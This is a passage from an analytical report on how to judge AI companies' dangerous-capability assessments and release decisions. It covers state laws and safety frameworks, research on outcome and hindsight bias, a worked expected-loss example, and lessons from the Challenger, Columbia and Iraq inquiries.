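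New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audit law follow California's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind California's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. This matters a great deal to reviewers, because they can't check a promise that the developer never spelled out.

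SB 53 enforces each company's own rule rather than setting a threshold for everyone, which gives companies an incentive to promise less. A developer that writes "we may consider halting" instead of "we will halt" has made a promise it can hardly break. Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. OpenAI's companion document for California and the EU has its own sections on when the company accepts a risk, who is responsible for managing it, and how changes to the framework get approved. A regulator may find it hard to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

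The federal government has relied on voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is not legally enforceable. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) had criticised an earlier proposal for federal vetting because officials could review a model but not block it. The same objection applies to an auditor if nobody is required to act on its findings.

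Evaluators who work inside a company could at least find out whether it had kept to its rule. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged that month to admit such evaluators. However, the first assessments under OpenAI's agreements do not cover dangerous capability, so they provide no outside opinion on whether a model has crossed a threshold such as Critical. Anthropic had taken a smaller but more definite step in April by authorising its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

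### Can a rule replace understanding?

Someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Defenders of rules can reply that this is a narrower question than whether to release the model, and that a company can decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while it was still unsure, and Anthropic introduced safeguards when it couldn't show that a model was below the threshold. If doubt always leads to more protection, a developer gains nothing from weak tests. But thresholds may then stop distinguishing between models. When no affordable test can clear a model of biological risk, every new model gets the same safeguards, which may be safe but means the assessment no longer affects the decision.

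More precise thresholds help only up to a point. OpenAI's framework counts a model as Critical for AI research if it cuts the time needed for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A reviewer could easily check this, but only after the dangerous acceleration had gone on for months, so the framework adds an earlier but vaguer sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Anthropic's new threshold for AI research was also numerical, a doubling of the rate of progress, but readers could take this to mean progress in AI capabilities or in researchers' productivity, and the company had to clarify it five weeks later.

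A company can also rewrite a rule when it becomes inconvenient. In 2025, OpenAI dropped an earlier statement that it would not release any model above "medium risk", though some experts praised its new framework for clearer risk categories (Fortune, 2025). xAI included specific thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

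Defenders point out that outsiders can only complain about such retreats because the company had published a rule. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, with a log of changes, and its critics used them. But a log doesn't stop a company from weakening the rule while it is testing a model. A better safeguard would be to hold the company to the version in force when testing began, and apply any weaker version only to later models. The board could allow exceptions if it published its reasons before the release.

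Even perfect compliance may be weak evidence that anyone understood the assessment. A rule might require a virology filter if a model answers more than 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly. The model might score 58 per cent, with a margin of error of five points, after only two days of testing. A chief executive who then released it without a filter would have followed the rule exactly. An auditor might not object. The outside reviews in Anthropic's earlier policy, for example, covered whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were sound.

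A count of violations can reveal little about the quality of a company's testing. In reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Each counts as one failure to follow the policy. The delay hardly mattered, and Anthropic said it had used the time to improve the tests. The missing techniques could have made a model look safer than it was, although the company judged that risk to be low. Anthropic then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, which made another late round less likely without necessarily making the tests better.

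The 60 per cent rule could be improved by allowing for the margin of error, as its defenders might point out, but only if someone notices the defect. A company that uses rules to avoid relying on its executives' understanding may have nobody making the decision who would notice. The people who write rules also cannot foresee everything. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training run or use of a model with tools. The breach happened during a cyber evaluation, and the company now requires monitoring for all such evaluations of its more capable models.

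A more modest defence is that a rule sets a minimum. An executive who misreads the assessment must still provide the basic safeguards, and one who understands it can do more than the rule requires. The rule could also specify when following it is not enough. If a result falls within the margin of error, or the testers report that they ran short of time, the chief executive would have to explain in writing why the usual response suits this model. In the invented case, she could not have released the model on a score of 58 without first explaining how much the two missing points mattered.

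## Judging by results

A company can follow all its own rules, and its chief executive can explain every test result, but the model it releases may still help someone kill people. Those who would judge by results consider this possibility decisive. Developers assess models for dangerous capabilities in order to prevent harm, they argue, so the way to find out whether the assessments work is to see how much harm occurs.

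The other measures can all look good while harm continues. If a company's tests miss four out of five dangerous models, the testers might still describe the tests fully, the executives might reason carefully from that description, and the company might do what its framework requires. A sharp reader could notice that the tests were weak, but if nobody does, the first sign of trouble will be the harm itself. Medicines regulators use outcome indicators for much the same reason.

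Results are also harder to fake than meeting minutes, because a company can improve its record of harm only by causing less harm or hiding it. Outsiders often have little other evidence. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran the best-known experiments on the dangers of judging by results, but they accept that outcomes are reasonable evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. They think this holds especially when the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge, as an AI company facing a regulator might.

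A court may also have good reason to punish a company more heavily when the harm is worse, because severe harm is a clue to negligence and a simple rule sets a clear precedent. But these reasons concern who should pay and how to deter carelessness, and a company could owe damages for a release that was sensible given everything it knew or could have found out.

### Stakes and odds

Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, reply that a decision should be judged separately from its outcome. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field in the 1960s, held that a good decision follows logically from what the decision maker believes and wants, while a good outcome is one that she values. Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called a decision a bet and wrote that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

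This standard is demanding. An executive who never ordered a cheap, useful test can't plead ignorance of the danger, because she could have known about it. Skipping the test was just as careless if the model turned out to be harmless.

### A thousand models

An invented example shows how far the two verdicts can come apart. One model in ten has a dangerous capability. The test detects it 80 per cent of the time, and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of the safe models. Releasing a dangerous model causes harm that costs 100. A delay, during which the company builds safeguards that prevent the harm, costs 5 whether or not the model was dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, the test would on average sort them like this:

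| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| All-clear | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

After a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is 80/170, or 47 per cent. After an all-clear it is 20/830, or 2.4 per cent. Delay is worth its cost whenever the chance of danger is above 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of 100 is 5. The company should therefore delay after a warning and release after an all-clear. The average loss per model under each policy is:

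- Release every model: 0.10 × 100 = 10.
- Delay every model: 5.
- Heed the test: 0.17 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.85.

Although more than half of the test's warnings are false alarms, following the test cuts the loss by almost three-quarters compared with releasing every model. Without a test, a company's best policy is to delay every model. Following the test reduces the loss by 2.15 per model compared with that policy, so a company would be making a mistake if it declined to run a test that cost less than that per model.

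Suppose an executive ignores all 170 warnings. In 90 cases, or 53 per cent, nothing bad happens, and a judge who looks only at results approves of those decisions. Yet all 170 decisions were equally bad, because each had an expected loss of 47, compared with a loss of 5 from a delay.

The same judge would be too hard on a company that acts on the test. Each of its 20 disasters follows an all-clear that its executives read, understood and acted on. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find that the company had used the assessment in every case and might conclude that assessments do no good. He would have to look at the other 980 models to see that the company would have had 100 disasters if it had released everything.

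The example makes judging by results look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that every dangerous model causes harm once released. If only one in five caused harm, and the harm was five times as large, the expected losses would stay the same, but about 91 per cent of ignored warnings would be followed by no harm. When harms are rare and very severe, an executive who ignores warnings will usually have no harmful releases on record.

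Overruling a warning can also be the right decision. If delay meant a loss of 60 instead of 5, for instance because the model was urgently needed to defend hospitals against an ongoing attack, releasing it after a warning would have the lower expected loss, at 47. Nearly half of those sound decisions would still end in harm. A reviewer can tell this executive from the reckless one only by checking how much loss each expected from the delay and whether that estimate was reasonable.

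### The same operation with two endings

A judge who has the full table could ignore the outcome. Baron and Hershey tested whether people do ignore it. They gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

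Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. The students saw both versions of each case, spaced apart, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. At the end, Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, though they had let outcomes affect their own ratings, and one was unsure. This is outcome bias, rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out.

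A second experiment, with 41 students and a scale from −30 to 30, included a decision about whether to order a test. A woman has a 5 per cent chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician would treat it at once only if the probability were at least 20 per cent. An X-ray detects 80 per cent of such cancers and gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the probability to only about 17 per cent, which is too low for immediate treatment, so the physician should not order the X-ray.

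| Decision | Rating if she had cancer | Rating if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Order the useless X-ray (negative), do not treat | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Order no X-ray, do not treat | −9.3 | −1.0 |

The outcome affected both ratings. But the students preferred the useless test regardless of the outcome, which should worry anyone who rewards companies for how much testing they do.

Students judging medical cases might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so 40 students rated decisions about gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. Students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of a rejected gamble also affected the ratings. The decision to take the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. In a further experiment, the outcomes of operations biased students'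 predictions of a physician's future competence, although the students knew that someone else performed the operations.

In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the mix in the other was unknown. In two versions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the other. She switched after a black card in the version where she lost, and after a red card in the version where she won. Switching makes sense after a black card, because it suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, and is a mistake after a red card. When she won, 13 students became more willing to let her choose for them again and one became less willing. When she lost, three became more willing and 12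 became less willing.

These were small groups of students at one university. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. Participants gave decisions that ended well an average rating of 1.78, and those that ended badly 0.68. The gap was about 1.1 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. It also appeared among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count.

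That number, 44, complicates the original explanation. Baron and Hershey's students mostly accepted that the outcome shouldn't count but failed to ignore it, while nearly everyone in the later study thought it should count. Warning reviewers to be fair would not help much if they think they already are. The replication used only one scenario and had no group that wasn't told the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that outcome bias is weaker in more senior people, but they also cite a study of professional basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after losing even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

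### Thinking one would have known

Baron and Hershey told people the odds, but investigators of a real release have to reconstruct them after learning the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) examined how knowing the outcome affects such estimates.

He gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. Among English-speaking students, those told no result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, and those told it had happened gave it 57.2 per cent. In all 24 comparisons,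 students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats than students who believed the Gurkhas had won, who thought it mattered rather little. Similarly, an investigator who reads a safety team's emails after a disaster may find one worried message that seems to explain it, though at the time that message was one of hundreds.

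In a second experiment, 80 students who had been told an outcome tried to answer as if they hadn't. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, with 94 students, some tried to guess the estimates of other students who did not know the outcome, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Of the three experiments, the third most closely resembles a review of someone else's decision. An investigator who makes the same mistake will believe the danger was more obvious to the chief executive than it was.

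People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which participants estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked what they had predicted, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An executive who says after a disaster that she had always been worried may therefore be sincerely misremembering.

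Replications of hindsight bias have been less consistent than those of outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. However, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference between the groups when they repeated it with 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all the comparisons.

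Meta-analyses suggest that hindsight bias is real and usually modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, analysed 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. They called the effect small and estimated that, depending on the task, at most 7 to 27 per cent of people might decide differently because of the bias, which could still mean one changed vote on a panel of five reviewers.

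Some of what looks like hindsight bias may be learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes work by Groß and colleagues in which people who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their earlier guesses, but also made better estimates for new objects. An investigator who has studied a disaster may well understand the risk better than anyone did before it. He goes wrong if he assumes that the executive had the same understanding when making the decision.

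Telling reviewers to beware of hindsight doesn't seem to help. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) already advises supervisors to consider what was known at the time before they comment on an officer's decision.

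An AI company could give a panel the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without revealing the outcome. This is impossible for a famous disaster, because everyone knows how it ended. The company could instead have outsiders grade every major decision within a week, before there is an outcome.

### How many releases it would take

Someone who favours judging by results might propose comparing companies over many decisions, because luck affects averages less. In the invented example, a company that releases everything causes harm with 10 per cent of its models, and one that heeds the test does so with 2 per cent. That fivefold difference sounds easy to detect.

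Statisticians usually plan such a comparison so that it has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, in either direction, and an 80 per cent chance of finding the real one. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of models needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.02)² ≈ 135.

More conservative versions of the formula, which suit rare events better, give about 160 models per group. A company with five major models a year would need 27 years to reach even 135, and by then its early models would be a poor guide to its current ones. The comparison would also require about 16 disasters, 13 or 14 of them at the careless company. If only one dangerous model in five caused visible harm, the rates of visible harm would be 2 per cent and 0.4 per cent, and each group would need more than 700 models.

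Short records are often misleading. After ten models each, the careless company has a 35 per cent chance of having caused no harm, and the careful one has an 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster. In about 42 per cent of such comparisons, the careless company's record would be at least as good as the careful one's.

### Delays with nothing to show for them

More data would not solve every problem, because a heeded warning often has no visible result. If the careful company delays all 170 models that drew a warning, its accountants can see 170 delays, a total cost of 850 and no disasters. Eighty of those delays each prevented harm worth 100, for a total of 8,000, and the other 90 prevented nothing. The two kinds of delay look the same afterwards, since in both the company paid 5 and nobody was hurt.

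This puts the people who heed warnings at a disadvantage in any argument about results. A sales director can name the customers who went to a competitor during a delay, but the safety team cannot say who would have died without it. Executives who judge the safety team by visible results will conclude that every warning was expensive and achieved nothing, and they may start to ignore warnings. In the example, ignoring the first one would then have a 53 per cent chance of appearing to be the right decision.

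A company can recover some of the missing information by keeping a copy of the model as it was when the warning came. Testers can examine it months later, in isolation and with better methods, to learn whether the danger was real. A competitor's release of a similar model without extra safeguards gives another hint, although its users and monitoring may differ. Neither method shows exactly what would have happened, but both can help separate the 80 warnings from the 90 false alarms without exposing the public to the models behind them.

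### Used or not, good or bad

Crossing the use of an assessment with the outcome gives four cases, with a reasoned refusal again counting as use.

| Case | Example | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Used, good outcome | The company delays after a warning, and nobody is hurt. | Very little by itself. Later tests on a saved copy of the model may show whether the delay was needed. |
| Used, bad outcome | The company releases a model after an all-clear, and harm follows. | Possibly that the test has a defect. It may also be one of the misses that everyone expected from an imperfect test. |
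| Not used, good outcome | Nobody reads the warning, and the model turns out to be harmless. | Where the process broke, at no cost in harm. Someone has to look, though, and a good outcome gives nobody a reason to. |
| Not used, bad outcome | Nobody reads the report, and harm follows. | Where the process broke. Reading the report would have helped only if it contained a warning. |

The qualification in the last row matters because in 20 of the 100 disasters at a company that never reads its reports, the report gave the all-clear, so reading it would have changed nothing. Both kinds of bad outcome have happened in real life. Over Iraq, leaders heeded some analysis that was wrong and ignored other analysis that was right.

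Inquiries concentrate on the two cases with bad outcomes. Baron and Hershey note that people don't usually set up commissions to examine policies that turned out well. An ignored warning that ended harmlessly is therefore the case most likely to go unexamined, although it shows the same broken process as an ignored warning that ended in disaster. A company could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of its decisions, regardless of outcome.

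### When outcomes are informative

A disaster can justify suspicion of a company before anyone has seen its records. Suppose that half of all companies heed their test results, half release every model, and an outsider can't tell them apart. If a model causes harm, the probability that its developer releases every model rises from 50 to 83 per cent, because such companies cause harm five times as often. If the model causes no harm, the probability falls only to 48 per cent. A disaster is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry, though one harmless release is almost no evidence that a company is careful. Once the inquiry has the full records of what the executives knew and how they reasoned, it should judge their decision by those records.

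Outcomes also become more useful when similar decisions recur. In Fischhoff's example, a judge has seen four struggles just like the one in Nepal, and the Gurkhas won two of them. If she hears that they won another, she can properly raise her estimate of their chances in the next. AI companies make few major release decisions, but they make some smaller decisions thousands of times, such as whether to block a request for help with a cyberattack. If the accounts that a filter lets through often turn out to belong to criminals, the company quickly learns something about the filter, but much less about whether its chief executive weighs warnings properly.

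Near misses, events that would have caused serious harm if one more thing had gone wrong, are more common than disasters. For example, a user might get past the safeguards and obtain a working attack plan, but be arrested before carrying it out. If 60 per cent of the careless company's models had a near miss and only 20 per cent of the careful company's did, the formula above would give about 20 models in each group instead of 135. However, near misses are useful for this comparison only if they have the same causes as disasters. A company that monitors its users closely will also find more near misses than one that doesn't, so a simple count could make the careful company look worse. Executives may also read a near miss as proof that the safeguards held.

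Forecasts are the easiest of these to collect, if people state them as probabilities and record them beforehand. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not) and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose that later tests reveal which of the 1,000 models were dangerous. A forecaster who ignored the test and always gave a 10 per cent chance of danger would score 0.09. One who said 47 per cent after each warning and 2.4 per cent after each all-clear would score 0.062. An executive who treated every warning as certain danger and every all-clear as certain safety would score 0.11, worse than the forecaster who ignored the test.

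A single forecast can't be graded fairly, since an event with a 2.4 per cent chance sometimes happens. A company could instead score many forecasts of less serious events, without waiting for a catastrophe. Before each release, the testers and the chief executive could each write down the probability that outsiders will get past the biology filter within 30 days, that the next round of tests will find a capability the last one missed, or that engineers will finish a promised safeguard on time. With ten such questions per release and five releases a year, the company could score forecasts on 50 questions by the following year.

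## What inquiries in other fields can establish

Suppose a company releases a model despite a warning from its own testers. The warning may never have reached the chief executive, she may have misunderstood it, or she may have understood and overruled it. The release looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A better distribution list would not help if she misunderstood the warning, and no remedy is needed if she overruled it for good reasons.

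People who want to measure understanding or use assume that a reviewer can tell these cases apart afterwards, while those who prefer fixed rules or results tend to doubt it. Official investigators faced the same problem after two space shuttle accidents and after the invasion of Iraq. They could question many of the people involved and read what they had written at the time, so their work gives a fair idea of how much a review can establish.

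### Reconstructing who knew what

An investigator usually starts with a timeline, because a warning that arrived after the decision can't have influenced it. For each person who had a say in the decision, the investigator notes what information they received, when, and from whom, relying as far as possible on e-mails, logs and faxes from the time.

She then compares successive drafts. If a caveat is in Monday's draft but missing from Thursday's, someone who handled the file in between probably removed it, and she knows whom to ask. Next she reads the meeting records. Transcripts are much better than minutes, because minutes usually give the decision but leave out the questions people asked, which are often the best evidence of what they understood.

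Next she interviews the witnesses separately, before they have heard one another's accounts, and asks each one what they were told and what they took it to mean. Finally she compares the accounts with one another and with the documents. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the witnesses have reason to blame each other. If two honest people leave a meeting with different ideas of what the testers recommended, the recommendation was probably unclear.

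Political scientists use a method called process tracing to test explanations. They break an explanation into steps, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it. Failing a "hoop test" rules a claim out, but passing doesn't prove it. "Smoking gun" evidence nearly proves a claim, and not finding any weakens the claim only slightly.

Testimony about the space shuttle Challenger provides an example of each. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the presidential commission investigating the accident (the Rogers Commission) that everyone had known of the concern about the seals, and that it was in the records of the readiness reviews for this flight. If he was right,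 those records had to mention it. The Commission found no mention of it in several inches of these records, so the claim failed its hoop test.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers gave a warning that did not reach the next level of management. Someone may have chosen not to pass it up, or it may have got lost. A member of the Commission asked Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, whether he had made that choice, and he replied, "That is correct, sir." His answer is the smoking gun for a deliberate choice, because someone who had merely forgotten to pass on the warning would be very unlikely to give it.

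An example with invented numbers shows why the two tests work so differently. Suppose an investigator at first thinks each claim is as likely to be true as false.

| | Hoop test | Smoking gun |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of finding it if the claim is false | 20% | 1% |
| Probability of the claim if she finds it | 83% | 95% |
| Probability of the claim if she doesn't | 6% | 45% |

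An investigator learns very little from failing to find an e-mail in which an executive admits to ignoring a warning, but much more from finding that the warning is missing from the file the executive supposedly read.

### Challenger

NASA's readiness reviews went up through four levels. Contractors at Level IV certified their work to project managers such as Mulloy at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired the final review at Level I.

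On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C). They feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them seal too slowly. Thiokol raised this at 5.45 p.m. in a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Reinartz's deputy understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested telling Aldrich, but Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising some questions for the right specialists to look into.

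In a second call, at 8.45 p.m., Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. More soot had leaked past the seals on the 53°F flight than on any other, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Mulloy argued that the data did not change NASA's existing reasons for accepting the joint. A senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by Thiokol's position but would not launch against its advice.

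Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they realised nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Later that night Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the area where ships were due to recover the boosters. Mulloy said he did not mention the argument about the seals, because he thought it was a matter for his level and that the conference call had settled it. Aldrich and Moore both testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. It would have helped Mulloy to say he had told Aldrich, so the agreement between their accounts is strong evidence that he had not.

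The case of William Lucas, the director of Marshall, is less clear. He was outside the formal chain for launch decisions. He first told the Rogers Commission that he had known only that Thiokol had raised a concern. When pressed, he said he had learned on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53 degrees. By then he had also seen a fax in which Thiokol recommended launching.

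The warning did not reach Aldrich or Moore that night. Lucas heard of it as a settled matter, and Mulloy heard it in full and rejected it, giving his reasons. Mulloy could explain Thiokol's argument to the Commission, which is some evidence that he had understood it. However, his confidence rested partly on two tests at 30°F that used a scaled-down device rather than a real joint.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The evidence about their motives is weaker than the evidence about who said what. Lund testified that the evening's discussion had left Thiokol having to prove that the boosters would fail, which it could not do. Another Thiokol manager said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

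The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different reading in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that over several years, engineers and managers had found damage to the seals, analysed it, judged it acceptable and flown again, until damage that the design did not allow for came to seem normal. She called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the managers had not knowingly broken rules or risked lives to keep to a schedule.

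Some of the Commission's evidence supports Vaughan. It found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to believe the damage was critical, and that NASA had played down the growing problems with the joint in briefings and reports to management. Aldrich went back through the earlier reviews and found that after early 1985 they mentioned seal erosion only as another instance that was not of concern. If Vaughan is right, a rule requiring managers to report serious problems would not have been enough, because those managers did not think the problem was serious. She and the Commission largely agree on the events of that night but disagree about why people acted as they did, which fax and telephone logs cannot settle.

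### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia 81 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had e-mails, running logs and meeting transcripts from the 16 days in between, so it could follow some of the caveats almost hour by hour.

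A team of engineers had estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a shuttle's heat-protection tiles. NASA had tested the formula on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The team thought the foam might be 640 times that size, and the Board later estimated it was about 400 times. The engineer who ran the formula had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

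Crater predicted that the foam had gone deeper than the thickness of the tile. The team discounted this result because the formula had exaggerated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. For the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, the engineers used a similar formula calibrated with ice. It implied that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and one of the paths they considered had an angle of 21 degrees. They judged the panels safe because foam is less dense than ice, but the foam had in fact broken one. Some of the engineers had been uncomfortable with the judgment.

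The team presented its findings on 24 January to Don McCormack, the manager of the engineering support room, in a crowded briefing. It stressed that nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit, and that it was using Crater far outside its tested range. But in the Board's view, the slides were poorly constructed and played down the main assumptions and uncertainties. The title of the best-known slide emphasised that the predictions were conservative, while the difference in size between the foam and the much smaller test pieces appeared only at the bottom.

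An hour later, McCormack summarised the findings for the mission management team without showing the slides. He said the size of the debris, the place it had hit and the angle were all very uncertain. He also called Crater the official evaluation tool, but he left out the caveat from the earlier meeting that most undermined the analysis, which was how far the foam was outside Crater's tested range. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and he said it did. Nobody asked a technical question.

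Engineers had also tried three times to get military photographs of the wing. The head of the film analysis group asked a launch manager, a contractor's manager asked the NASA manager Lambert Austin, and Rodney Rocha, who co-led the debris team, wrote to his own superiors. The first two approaches led to calls to the Defense Department. Ham asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for photographs, but she never asked the debris team, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes.

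The debris team took this as a final refusal of its request, although it was partly a response to other requests. The team's other leader had learned from a contractor's manager that only a "mandatory need" would justify photographs. When the Board later asked what that meant, most of the team shrugged. The team needed photographs to find out how serious the damage was, but it would have had to show that the damage was serious before it could get them.

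Two documents show that drafts can reveal a lot but can also easily mislead. The agenda for the team's meeting that afternoon included a discussion of the rationale for "mandatory" viewing of the damage. Earlier agendas hadn't used that phrase, so the Board inferred that the agenda's author already knew of the managers' decision. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling that decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible, then printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. An investigator who found the printout and didn't ask him about it might have concluded that his managers had ignored the strongest warning of the mission.

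Establishing what Ham had known also took some care. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that Ham, who led the mission management team, had no knowledge of the three requests. The Board found that Austin had telephoned her about the approaches he and the launch manager had made. She said publicly that she had not known the debris team wanted photographs, so she could have known that somebody was asking for them but not that it was the people analysing the damage. Even with all its records, the Board described its account of those 90 minutes as what had "likely" happened.

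### Iraq

Claims about a danger can change as people pass them on. Warnings at NASA had become weaker by the time they reached its leaders, and claims about the danger from Iraq had become stronger by the time the public heard them before the 2003 invasion.

On 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies sent Congress an estimate that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons agents. According to an essay by FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, no earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons. The new upper figure was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. Three days later the CIA published a white paper based on the estimate. The public version left out phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" and played down the disagreements among the agencies.

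The British government published a dossier that September in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. FPRI quotes a press officer suggesting that using the committee's name would make the text more interesting to the media. Downing Street staff knew of gaps in the evidence, but Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed, and authoritative". In his official review in 2004, Lord Butler compared the dossier with the committee's own assessments and concluded that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

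Comparing documents in this way can establish that a caveat disappeared, and between which two versions, but it is less good at establishing why. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Collection and Analysis on Iraq*, disagree with FPRI about the reason. These four former senior intelligence officers, who reviewed the agencies' work under contract to the CIA, found that the analysis of Iraq's weapons was badly wrong, that it relied heavily on information from before late 1998, and that nobody had tested its main assumptions. They concluded that policymakers had mostly deferred to the agencies on weapons, believing that secret information gave the agencies unique expertise.

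FPRI blames political pressure, arguing that from the summer of 2002 officials kept returning to the same questions until analysts understood which answers they wanted. The estimates became more alarming that summer without much new evidence, which supports this account. But FPRI also accepts that analysts already suspected Iraq of keeping some banned weapons, which fits the account of Kerr and colleagues better, and pressure may have strengthened that suspicion.

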